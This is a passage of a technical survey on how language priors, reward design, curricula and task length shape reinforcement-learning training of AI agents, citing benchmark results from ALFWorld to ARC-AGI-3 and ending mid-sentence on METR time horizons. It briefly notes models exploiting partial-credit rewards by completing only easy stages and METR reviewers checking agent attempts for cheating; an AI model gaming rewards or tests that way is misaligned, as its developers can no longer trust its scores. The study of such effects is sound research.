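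The trained agents in this comparison also started with pretrained knowledge of language. According to *WebShop* (2022), the paper that introduced the environment, they used two small pretrained language models, BERT to choose buttons and BART to write search queries. Starting the button-choosing network from random weights instead cut the imitation-trained agent's success rate by nearly two-thirds. An agent that kept BERT but trained with RL alone, without first imitating recordings of human shoppers, did worse than a rule that searches for the whole instruction and buys the first result.

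RL after imitation raised the average score, which gives credit for partly correct purchases, from 59.9 to 62.4. But it also cut the average length of an attempt from 9.4 pages to 4.8, compared with 11.3 for a human expert. The agent compared fewer products and more often chose the wrong colour or size.

Training has since overtaken prompting in both environments, at least for small models. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by RL. Given only a ReAct prompt, the model completes 31.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 19.5% of WebShop tasks. After training it completed 96.1% and 82.6%. The much larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, without any training on the tasks, reached 60.3% and 35.9%. (They copied the figures for the untrained models from earlier papers.)

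Like the jump-start method, their training works backwards from the end of the task, but it takes its starting points from a recorded solution instead of a guide policy. So the agent had help from the language prior, a recorded solution for each training task, and an environment that can restart from any point. Du and colleagues note that learning stops if every sampled attempt fails, the same problem RL from scratch has on a closed lock.

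Stronger models have made this training less necessary for ALFWorld. In the experiments on exploring first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed nearly all the tasks without it, though under a different protocol.

ALFWorld results also depend heavily on the scaffold, the program around the model. In *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), the same model completed 42.3% of 2,133 tasks with a baseline scaffold and 66.2% when the scaffold added written instructions for each family of tasks. A scaffold can also lower the completion rate. *HarnessNet* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27b completed 56.9% of the test tasks with no scaffold and 22.0% with the researchers' initial scaffold. These differences are as large as many of those between trained and prompted agents.

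An average can also obscure which kinds of task an agent fails. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), a ReAct agent using Gemma-4-26B completed 20.1% of ALFWorld tasks, far below PaLM's result four years earlier. It succeeded on 95.8% of the tasks that only required fetching an object and on none that required cleaning, heating or cooling one, even when its score counted five attempts. A model this good at fetching objects surely knows what a fridge is for, so it was probably stuck on some convention of the game. With the paper's method for better predicting what each action would do, the same model completed 74.2% of the cleaning tasks and 95.2% of the cooling tasks.

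### Minecraft, Crafter and Pokémon

To obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a player must collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone with it, smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and find a diamond deep underground. Several research groups have tried to build agents that can do this, using very different kinds of prior knowledge.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent on online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours with their keys recorded, and trained a network to infer the keys from the picture. They used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play. They then trained the policy further with RL, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and penalising it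 for drifting too far from the imitated behaviour.

The final agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Skilled people usually need more than twenty minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make one. The same RL algorithm, with the same interface but a randomly initialised policy, earned almost no reward, which is good evidence that the prior made the difference. Even with the prior, RL still took about 1.4 million episodes, or 17 billion steps.

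A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) presented DreamerV3, an agent that obtained diamonds without any human data. DreamerV3 learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on those predictions. It found diamonds within 100 million steps, less than 1% of the number used in VPT's RL stage. However, its interface was easier. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, while VPT had to move a mouse over a menu. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because a policy that still acts partly at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break them. DreamerV3 received a reward for each new item on the way to a diamond.

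DreamerV3 shows that an agent can do better from scratch than VPT's algorithm did. A better algorithm and shorter action sequences can replace much of what human data provide.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) needed no training in the game. It prompted GPT-4 to propose its own next goal, write a short program to achieve it, and read the error messages if the program failed. The agent stored programs that worked and reused them. Within 160 rounds of prompting it collected 63 different items, and it reached diamond tools in one of three runs. But it received the state of the game as text instead of seeing the screen, and its programs called ready-made functions for walking and mining instead of pressing keys, so one line of code could replace hundreds of VPT's actions.

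In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap returned to keyboard and mouse controls with Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained a model of the game on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then used RL to train the agent inside that model. The agent still needed trials, but it made them all in simulation and took no actions in the real game until its test. In the test, it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%.

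Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements. SPRING, an agent that Wu and colleagues built in 2023, gave GPT-4 the source text of the paper that introduced the game and a fixed series of questions before each move. Without any training, SPRING unlocked an average of 12.3 achievements per episode, compared with 11.7 for DreamerV3 after a million steps. SPRING received a text description of the screen, while DreamerV3 had to learn from the image.

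That lead did not last. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained an agent from scratch for a million steps on a faster rewrite of Crafter. It earned 69.7% of the maximum reward, or about 15 achievements, compared with 65.0% for human experts. RL from scratch can do well without a manual in a world this small, where a beginner can achieve much and rewards are frequent.

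Both approaches have also finished Pokémon games, which take people dozens of hours. In 2025 a group of hobbyists and researchers finished *Pokémon Red* with a network of fewer than ten million parameters, trained by RL on many copies of the game at once. They designed detailed rewards for exploration and story events and scripted some of the awkward parts. The same year, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* without training on it, according to Google's technical report on the model. Its first run took 813 hours and its second, with an improved scaffold, took about half as long. The scaffold read the map from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text.

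Gemini's pretrained knowledge of Pokémon didn't always help. It once spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a thirsty guard. Players need the tea in a later remake, but it doesn't exist in the original game, which Gemini was playing.

The following table sets the main results side by side.

| Environment | Method | Prior data | Training in the environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
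| ALFWorld | BUTLER | 100,000 expert recordings per task type | Imitation | 37% of tasks |
| ALFWorld | PaLM with ReAct | Text, two examples per task type | None | 71% with the best prompt |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B (Du and colleagues) | Text, recorded solutions | RL | 96.1% |
| WebShop | Imitation and RL | Two small language models, 1,012 recordings | RL on 10,587 instructions | 28.7% |
| WebShop | PaLM with ReAct | Text, one example | None | 40.0% |
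| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B (Du and colleagues) | Text, recorded solutions | RL | 82.6% |
| Minecraft | VPT | 70,000 hours of video | About 17 billion steps | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Minecraft | DreamerV3 | None | 100 million steps | Finds diamonds, with an easier interface |
| Minecraft | Voyager | Text | None (160 rounds of prompting) | 63 different items |
| Minecraft | Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours of recorded play | None | Diamond in 0.7% of episodes |
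| Crafter | DreamerV3 | None | 1 million steps | 11.7 of 22 achievements |
| Crafter | SPRING | Text, including the game's paper | None | 12.3 of 22 achievements |
| Crafter (rewrite) | Dedieu and colleagues | None | 1 million steps | About 15 of 22 achievements |

Differences between rows of this table don't measure the value of a prior, because the Minecraft agents pursued different targets through different controls, and only VPT's own comparison changed the prior alone. "None" in the fourth column also leaves out pretraining. PaLM had processed 780 billion tokens of text before it saw its first ALFWorld task, far more data than BUTLER's recordings, so a prompted model that needs no trials has not learned more efficiently than an agent trained from scratch. Leaving out pretraining is less of a problem for the hardness argument than it sounds, because developers pretrain a model once and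 can then use it for any number of tasks.

Solutions to ALFWorld and WebShop have been on the internet for years, and Pokémon walkthroughs for decades, so a model's training data may include solutions to the tasks it is tested on. This would still reduce the number of trials the model needs, but its score would be a poor predictor of its performance on tasks without published solutions.

### When the prior does not fit

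Language models made little progress in NetHack when Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested them on *BALROG*, a collection of games, even though wide reading should help a model play it. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 with thousands of rules, and players have explained nearly all of them online. Its levels are random, so a player can't memorise a route. The best model tested, o1-preview, made about 1.6% progress towards winning. Some models died in the game from eating rotten food, although they could explain that eating it is dangerous.

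These models are two years old, and their successors are far stronger on most tests. Agents trained from scratch had not mastered NetHack either, and in a 2021 contest hand-written programs beat the ones that learned. The result therefore shows that pretrained knowledge was insufficient in this case, but it gives no reason to prefer learning without it.

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, acting directly, did well on a set of web tasks but poorly on NetHack, the word game Wordle and controlling a simulated robot arm. To look for the reason, they tested whether language models understood how these environments work. In one test, the models saw the current situation and an action, and had to choose which of two observations would come next. In another, they had to choose which of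 two actions had led from one observation to the next. The models did relatively poorly on both tests, where random guessing would be right half the time.

The same knowledge was more useful for providing rewards. Klissarov and colleagues had smaller language models compare pairs of observations and pick the one closer to the goal. They trained a reward function on the answers, then used it instead of the environment's own reward to train an ordinary RL agent. This agent did well in all four environments. In a simple test room with a key, a locked door and a goal, the learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. A model that can't play a game may still be able to recognize progress, which is enough to split a long credit assignment problem into shorter ones. But the agent still has to learn from its own trials.

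Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, call the underlying problem a *prior-dynamics mismatch*. A language model rates actions by how plausible they sound, while their real value depends on how the particular environment responds. The researchers tested this on text adventures, the kind of game on which CALM had needed millions of steps, and built a matched comparison. UniZero is an agent that learns a model of the game from scratch and searches through possible futures before each move. PriorZero is the same agent with one addition. At the start of each search, it mixes its own preferences among the available actions equally with those of a small language model:

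P(a) = ½ × P_game(a) + ½ × P_language(a).

For all later moves in the search, the agent relies only on what it has learned about the game. At one point the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out. Its learned model still favoured north, but the language model, given the room's description, put most of its probability on west, which led back to the hallway. Mixing the two models got the agent out of the loop.

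In two of the four games, PriorZero reached high scores much sooner than UniZero. In *Zork1*, which takes more than 300 steps and offers over 50 actions at a time, PriorZero's final score was higher than UniZero's. In *Detective*, which takes fewer than 100 steps and offers fewer than ten actions at a time, UniZero learned quickly without any language prior, and PriorZero overtook it only later. We would expect this from the lock calculations, since a prior that narrows the choice at each step helps more when there are more choices and more steps.

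The benefit depended on letting the prior change. When Xiong and colleagues kept the language model fixed, it helped early on, then held the agent back, and in *Detective* the results were poor. The language model acting alone made little progress in that game. They got the best results by alternating between updating the learned game model and training the language model on its estimates of which actions had paid off. Training both from the very beginning ruined the language model, because the early estimates were mostly noise. (They ran the main comparison three times but each failed variant only once.)

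On BabyAI, a set of tasks in a grid of rooms, PriorZero averaged only slightly higher than UniZero (0.82 versus 0.79). Most BabyAI commands are simple enough to learn by trial and error. But on one group of tasks that combine several instructions, PriorZero scored 0.96 while UniZero learned nothing useful. An average over many tasks can therefore hide how much a prior helps on a few of them.

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, used a fixed language model in a stricter way. It proposes a handful of actions, and a value function Q, learned by RL, chooses among them. With many proposals, the probability of an action a in situation s becomes proportional to

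P_language(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where a small α gives more weight to experience and a large one to the prior. They report that this cut the number of samples needed by more than 90% when the agent learned from recorded data. In the formula, an action to which the language model gives zero probability stays at zero, however valuable it is. With only a few proposals, the same happens in practice to actions that the model merely considers unlikely.

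People have also written little about what matters in physical control. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes two runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 controlled simulated bodies by writing code. In ALFWorld, it took eight rounds of code to switch on a lamp while holding an object. In another simulator, it had to find a couch and sit on it, and had not done so after 70 rounds. Single runs don't establish a success rate, but the contrast fits the old prediction that a model could run a company while a robot still fails to fetch coffee.

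### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on general reasoning, designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to keep this kind of knowledge from helping. Its games have no instructions or stated goal, but people can solve all of them. Each game is a grid of coloured cells with no text, and as in Dubey's disguised platform game, no object looks like a key. Most of the games used for scoring are not public, so a model can't have trained on their solutions.

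The score rewards learning with few actions. If people meeting a level for the first time need h actions and the agent needs a, a completed level earns

min(1, h / a)²,

and an unfinished level earns nothing. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Blind trial and error therefore scores close to zero even if it eventually works.

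StochasticGoose, an agent that learned from scratch, won a 2025 preview contest, which used different scoring, with 12.58%. It was a small image network that started each game with no knowledge and learned during play which actions changed the picture, so it could stop wasting moves on the others. The runner-up, which built a map of the states it had visited, scored 6.71%. The reply to the hardness argument looked weakest at this point, because heavily pretrained agents were losing to a small network in games that resembled nothing in their training text.

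When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, a scaffold that works the same way for every company's models. If Astra had completed every level with equal efficiency, this score would mean that it took about 1.26 times as many actions as people did. Its actual performance presumably varied across levels.

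The same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which lets a model use its developer's own features for managing context. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the program around it. A plausible explanation is that a game can run for hundreds of actions, and the agent can use what it has learned about the rules only while that knowledge remains in the text the model reads. If the harness drops the note that red cells are walls, the agent has to take more actions to rediscover this, and those extra actions lower its score sharply because the score is squared.

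Astra learned the hidden games about as fast as people do, even though nobody had written a guide to them. These results weaken the view that language models need fewer trials only on tasks they have read about. But the scores don't show where Astra got this ability. The foundation published some sample games, and developers can produce many more of the same general kind and train on them by RL. A model trained this way would need few actions in a new game because it had already taken a very large number in similar ones.

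## Training experiments that vary the base model, the reward and the task length

ARC-AGI-3 scores show how few actions a finished model needs in a new game, but not how much reward its developers used to train it. Researchers can study how much reward training takes by running the same RL procedure several times and changing one thing between runs, such as the starting model, the reward or the task length. They mostly use small open models, because an RL run on a small model takes little enough compute to repeat.

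### Changing the prior

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, chose a task simple enough to let them measure the prior directly. The model had to write a particular film quote about life and a box of chocolates. They made two altered copies of each of four open models. They fine-tuned one copy on text that included the quote, which raised the probability of producing it, and trained the other to avoid it. Then they ran RL on every version, rewarding only responses that contained the whole quote.

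The table gives the share of responses that contained the quote before and after RL.

| Model | Raised prior | Unaltered model | Suppressed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Every version that started at 3.5% or more ended above 90%, while those that started at 0.5% or less all ended at 10% or lower. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then learned quickly. Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four models, but the unaltered version never produced the quote in 10,000 responses, so RL had nothing to reinforce.

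These results don't establish a fixed threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%, because the two figures come from different models and a larger training budget would probably shift any threshold. If each training step draws 100 responses, a model with an initial success rate of 3.5% succeeds three or four times per step on average, and one with a rate of 0.5% succeeds once every two steps. At one in a million, a model succeeds once in 10,000 steps. The number of attempts needed for a first success is inversely proportional to the initial success rate, which is consistent with the coverage theorems. The run that Clay and colleagues count as a failure still raised the success rate twentyfold, from 0.5% to 10%.

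### Changing the reward

The same researchers then tested a dense reward that gave credit for near misses. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn a response into the quote, divided that number by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from one. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the all-or-nothing reward. But a response with one wrong word earns nearly the full reward, and the copy with the raised prior ended up producing the exact quote less often than under the all-or-nothing reward.

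They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 67 of them and the other 51. Both contain (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

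The model got this right in about 4% of 128 attempts. RL that rewarded only the answer 117 raised the rate to 10.2%. A similar prior had been enough for the film quote, which is another reason to doubt that a single threshold applies to every task. The researchers then had a larger language model award partial credit for five stages of the solution, from 0.05 for setting up the factorisation to 0.25 for noticing that (0, 0) had been counted twice. With this reward, the success rate reached 92.2%.

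The later stages earned more because a model that gets equal credit for every stage may complete only the easy ones. The researchers also deducted points for repeating steps that had already earned credit. To design this reward, they had to know the solution and anticipate how a model might exploit the scoring. Because the experiment used one problem and a reward written for it, it shows that partial credit can make a large difference, but not how large the difference usually is.

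Partial credit worked from priors of 0.5% and 4%, but no version that started at a measured 0% ever reached the target, with either kind of reward. Of those, the suppressed copy on the AIME problem came closest. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the amount an answer of 118 earns, so it may have learned everything except the last subtraction. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that has almost no support in the base model, which is a stronger claim than these results justify.

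### Learning from 24 scenarios

When the prior is good, RL can improve an agent using very few different tasks. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions that an agent can call from code. In one typical task, the agent has to search text messages for how much the user owes two friends for a trip, then pay them. A training attempt could take up to 40 rounds of writing code and reading the result.

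An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B completed 39.2% of the test tasks without RL training. After the researchers trained it with LOOP, their RL method, on 24 scenarios with three variants each, it completed 71.3%, compared with 61.9% for OpenAI's much larger o1. On a harder set that included apps absent from training, its success rate rose from 21.0% to 45.7%.

Training used 24 scenarios but many more trials. The agent made six attempts at each of the 72 variants, or 432 attempts in a single pass through the tasks, and RL keeps collecting new attempts as the policy changes. The reward was also dense, since each attempt earned the share of automatic tests it passed.

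The changes in the agent's behaviour help explain why so few scenarios were enough. After training, it looked up documentation about 60% more often, gave up after a failed call about a third as often, and used "assuming" and related words about a thirtieth as often. For example, the untrained agent assumed that the user's roommates were the same people as the user's friends in the payment app, while the trained agent looked the roommates up. The model already did the right thing some of the time, so RL only had to reinforce a few good behaviours, which are useful in any app.

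The agent also kept trying different approaches. In 100 attempts at one task after training, it succeeded 98 times, and 94 of these successes used a sequence of calls that no other attempt used. Chen and colleagues think this variety helped the agent find better solutions early on and later kept it from memorising one solution per task.

Fine-tuning on reference solutions instead lowered the success rate to 6.2%. The people who wrote the solutions probably already knew how the apps worked, so the solutions don't show how to look things up.

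### Adding ability or concentrating it

LOOP made existing behaviours more frequent, and Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL does only this for reasoning models. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, relies on *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. According to Clay and colleagues, models trained with RL do better when k is small, but base models catch up as k grows.

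Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate has risen from 2% to 30%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only the first.

If Yue and colleagues are right, the number of samples RL needs depends on how often the base model already succeeds. Training then replaces the repeated attempts that the base model would need on every new problem. That is valuable for long tasks, where an agent can't make 128 attempts at every step. But where the base model almost never succeeds, training would need too many samples to be practical.

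Some of the gains from RL require no information from the reward. Clay and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves at mathematics when it is trained with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics problems. They attribute this to random rewards reinforcing whatever a model produces most often, which for this model is often the right answer. When they trained OLMo 3, which has a weaker mathematical prior, in the same way, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. An improvement after RL is therefore not always evidence that the model learned from the reward.

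The dispute is hard to settle with existing models because nobody knows exactly what their training text contained. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this by pretraining their own models from random weights. The models had to craft an item from an inventory, for instance by combining two materials into a gel and using the gel in a later recipe. The prompt did not contain the recipes, so the models had to learn them in pretraining. Tasks took from one to about twenty steps.

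In one set of experiments, the researchers varied the quality of the demonstrations. The agent worked out which ingredients it needed and chose those in the good demonstrations, but picked materials without planning in the bad ones. The researchers then ran RL with a pass-or-fail reward on either short tasks (up to five steps) or long ones (nine or more). They compared this with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model makes its own attempts and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The table gives the average success rate across short, middle and long test tasks.

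| Demonstrations in pretraining | Before RL | RL on short tasks | RL on long tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Equal mix of good and bad | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| Twice as many bad as good | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

RL did not improve the model trained only on good demonstrations. Men and colleagues think this model had no bad habit to drop, and that its remaining errors came from recipes it did not know well, which fine-tuning on examples can teach much better than reward can. When the model was trained on an equal mix of good and bad demonstrations, RL made it plan the good way more often. All the RL tasks were about alchemy, but the models also improved at farming and electronics tasks, so they had learned something more general than particular recipes.

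When most of the demonstrations were bad, RL still helped on short training tasks but failed on long ones, where the model almost never succeeded. The teacher's feedback worked on both because it did not depend on the model reaching the end of the task. But this method requires a teacher that can already do the task, and the distilled model tended to explore less afterwards.

Men and colleagues also doubt that pass@k is a good measure of what a base model can do on long tasks. If a model gets each of 15 steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in 33,000 attempts, so its pass@128 is only 0.4%. If RL raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it completes the task 46% of the time. This looks like a new ability when only complete tasks are measured, even though RL has made the model more reliable at steps it already got right half the time. The amount of training needed depends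 less on whether the ability counts as new than on whether RL can reinforce the steps separately or has to wait for a complete success.

### Length alone

Longer tasks usually also involve more facts and harder decisions. To isolate the effect of length in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built sets of tasks that had the same rules, required the same kind of reasoning and differed only in the number of actions. They found that greater length alone made RL severely unstable, because successes became harder to find and it became harder to tell which actions deserved credit.

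Kim and colleagues found that shortening the horizon stabilised training and improved performance on long tasks. Models trained this way also generalised better to longer versions of the tasks. So task length itself makes training harder, as assumed in the hardness argument, but training on shorter horizons can reduce this difficulty.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, instead built long problems by chaining short ones from GSM8K so that each answer became an input to the next. In their example, a babysitter's earnings help determine the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet determines the length of a letter. They rewarded the model only if its final answer was correct.

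Their model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to additional skills that chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

They then trained the model in stages, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. This *curriculum* raised its accuracy on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 18.8%. With the same amount of computation, training only on single problems left it at 6.7%. Training only on five-problem chains lowered it to 3.2%, and a random mixture of lengths lowered it to 0.5%.

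The curriculum works because each stage makes success more frequent at the next. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, which it had never practised. RL could then reinforce about one attempt in six at the start of the four-problem stage, instead of one in fifteen. The model can learn to do the individual steps and carry results forward while tasks are short and successes are common. After that, it needs only a little more skill for each additional step.

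The paper's headline gain of up to 2.06 times comes from a different test, the 2024 AIME. After training only on chains of school problems, the model's average score on that test rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half problems out of 30 to about three. Ordinary RL on single problems reached 6.9%. Most other gains were smaller. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary RL. Accuracy doubled on logic puzzles but fell slightly on geometry.

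Motwani and colleagues also present their results as a reply to Yue and colleagues. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, their model beat the base model even when both had 128 attempts. They take this as proof of new ability. It may not be, because, as the calculation with 15 steps shows, a base model that usually gets the individual steps right can still fail 128 times in a row. The experiment does show that RL can make a model succeed at tasks where its initial success rate is too low to start RL on those tasks directly.

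### The proof of exponential savings

*h1* also contains a theorem about curricula. The signal-to-noise ratio of a batch of N attempts is proportional to N × s, where s is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, s is about one in a million, so training directly on the full task needs batches of a million attempts or more, and each additional step doubles the required batch size.

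In a curriculum, the model has already learned the earlier steps when it starts on a new one. If the goal is to complete the 20-step task half the time, the model must get each step right about 96.6% of the time, since 0.966^20 is about 0.5. At the start of every stage, it completes all the earlier steps at least half the time and the new step half the time, so at least a quarter of its attempts earn a reward.

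The batch size still has to grow in proportion to the number of steps in the task, because the last improvements depend on rare failures. A 200-step task requires 99.65% accuracy per step, and close to that level, the model fails at the new step only about once in 290 attempts. With batches that grow this way, the total number of samples increases polynomially with the task's length instead of exponentially.

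Motwani and colleagues prove that rewarding each step directly gives the same exponential saving as a curriculum. We would expect this, because both methods give feedback on partial progress instead of only at the end. A dense reward requires someone to judge the steps of a long task, while a curriculum requires shorter versions of the task with answers that a program can check. Shorter versions are easy to make for chained school problems but hard to make for a task such as running a company for a year, which has no obvious two-step version.

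The theorem also makes the simplifying assumptions that each step has its own adjustable parameters and some shared ones, that the model does not forget earlier stages, and that every new step can still be learned at a reasonable speed.

### When short training does not carry over

Training a model on the parts of a task does not always teach it to do the whole task. When Men and colleagues pretrained a model only on tasks of one to five steps, it solved 93% of such tasks within eight attempts but no tasks of nine or more steps. The pretraining had included the recipes it needed, but no examples of using them in a long sequence.

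In the same study, adding a small number of long tasks to the data greatly improved the model's success on tasks of that length. When the researchers added 5% of the available tasks of six to eight steps, the model's success within eight attempts on such tasks rose from 0.8% to 51.9%. Adding 5% of the longest tasks raised success on those from close to zero to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5%.

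*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on four-step tasks until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. In the sixteen-step tasks, it chose the right next action only half the time, even when given a correct record of all the previous steps. The training was supervised, so the result might differ for RL.

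These failures don't contradict the successes of Kim's and Motwani's groups. In *h1*, training on single problems hardly improved performance on chains either, and progress depended on practising chains slightly shorter than the target. Kim's group used tasks that differed only in length, which probably makes skills easier to transfer. Most long human tasks leave some record of how the parts fit together, so a model trained on internet text has a better start than a model that has seen only short recipes. But the amount of such text probably varies widely by kind of task.

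### How much an episode can teach

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt takes, and it provides that much only when success and failure are equally likely. It provides about 0.22 bits at a success rate of 3.5%, 0.05 bits at 0.5%, and 0.00002 bits at one in a million. A recorded solution of 10,000 tokens contains 10,000 bits if each token carries one bit of surprise on average, although much of that information is about wording.

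If the rewards in LOOP had been pass or fail, each attempt would have provided at most one bit of information, so the 432 attempts in one pass through the tasks would have provided at most 432 bits. By this rough measure, that is far too little to teach an agent 457 functions from nothing, but it can be enough to choose between a few habits the model already has. Partial credit and a teacher that comments on every token both provide more information per attempt. The limit matters less in mathematics, where the answer follows from things the model already knows and the reward only has to steer it towards the right way of working.

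Learning also slows when an algorithm can't tell which actions deserve credit. The usual update subtracts an average from the reward and multiplies the result by a sum with one term for each action. If the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the reward is still a single number. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of the outcome after a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can't be true of a reward that is always 0 or 1, because its variance never exceeds a quarter, but the noise can grow exponentially relative to the signal if the probability of success shrinks exponentially. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, concludes that no multiplier based on the horizon alone applies to all tasks.

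Crediting the wrong actions can also teach an agent bad habits. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained a web agent only on its successful attempts, with a limit of 20 steps. These attempts often included going back or trying random links, so the agent at first learned to favour those actions. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* points out the opposite error, in which an attempt fails at the end and training penalises the correct early actions along with the mistake.

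Researchers therefore often start with a low limit on the number of steps and raise it as the agent improves. *Long-MDR* (2026) raised the limit to 75 rounds of tool use for agents that search for information. When the limit was fixed at 75 from the start, performance eventually declined even though the training loss kept falling. However, *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a high limit of 50 helped on AppWorld, where tasks often require work in several apps, though it made training unstable on a benchmark of function calls.

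### Tasks that take twelve hours

When an agent works for most of a day, the length of each attempt becomes a problem in itself. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers by reading each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take more than twelve hours, and the researchers considered RL on complete attempts infeasible.

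Most of the agent's improvement came from imitating Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers had Claude produce thousands of attempts, kept the good ones, and cut them into overlapping segments short enough for their model to process. Each segment began with the task and the contents of the paper. Fine-tuning on these segments raised the average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such tasks, from 38.6 to 55.9.

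RL then added another 6.7 points. Training started with short time limits and extended them in stages. A judge model compared the agent's unfinished work with a detailed list of requirements, so the agent could earn reward for part of a reproduction without working for twelve hours.

*KLong* also provides some evidence about what a scaffold can't supply. Before the special fine-tuning, the model had already trained on coding, mathematics and search, and it could use tools to work on the task, but it stopped after an average of 115 turns. After the fine-tuning, it continued for an average of 733 turns. Because the baseline already had some training, the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have got with prompting alone.

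The finished agent, which has 106 billion parameters, scored 62.6. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model about ten times its size, scored 51.3, and Claude scored 69.8. The agent's developers needed comparatively little RL because they could copy Claude, which was already good at the task. The number of trials Claude needed is unknown because companies don't disclose the full details of how they train their commercial models.

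## What frontier agents do on long tasks

Companies disclose little about how they train their strongest models, but outsiders can measure what those models do. If long tasks were as hard to learn as the hardness argument implies, AI systems would keep improving at short tasks but still fail at long ones. METR's time horizons are the best-known test of whether this is happening.

### How METR measures a time horizon

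METR's current suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to make timed attempts, and it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the others, it relies mainly on estimates.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the procedure. An agent makes six separate attempts at each task, a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the agent's predicted chance of success is

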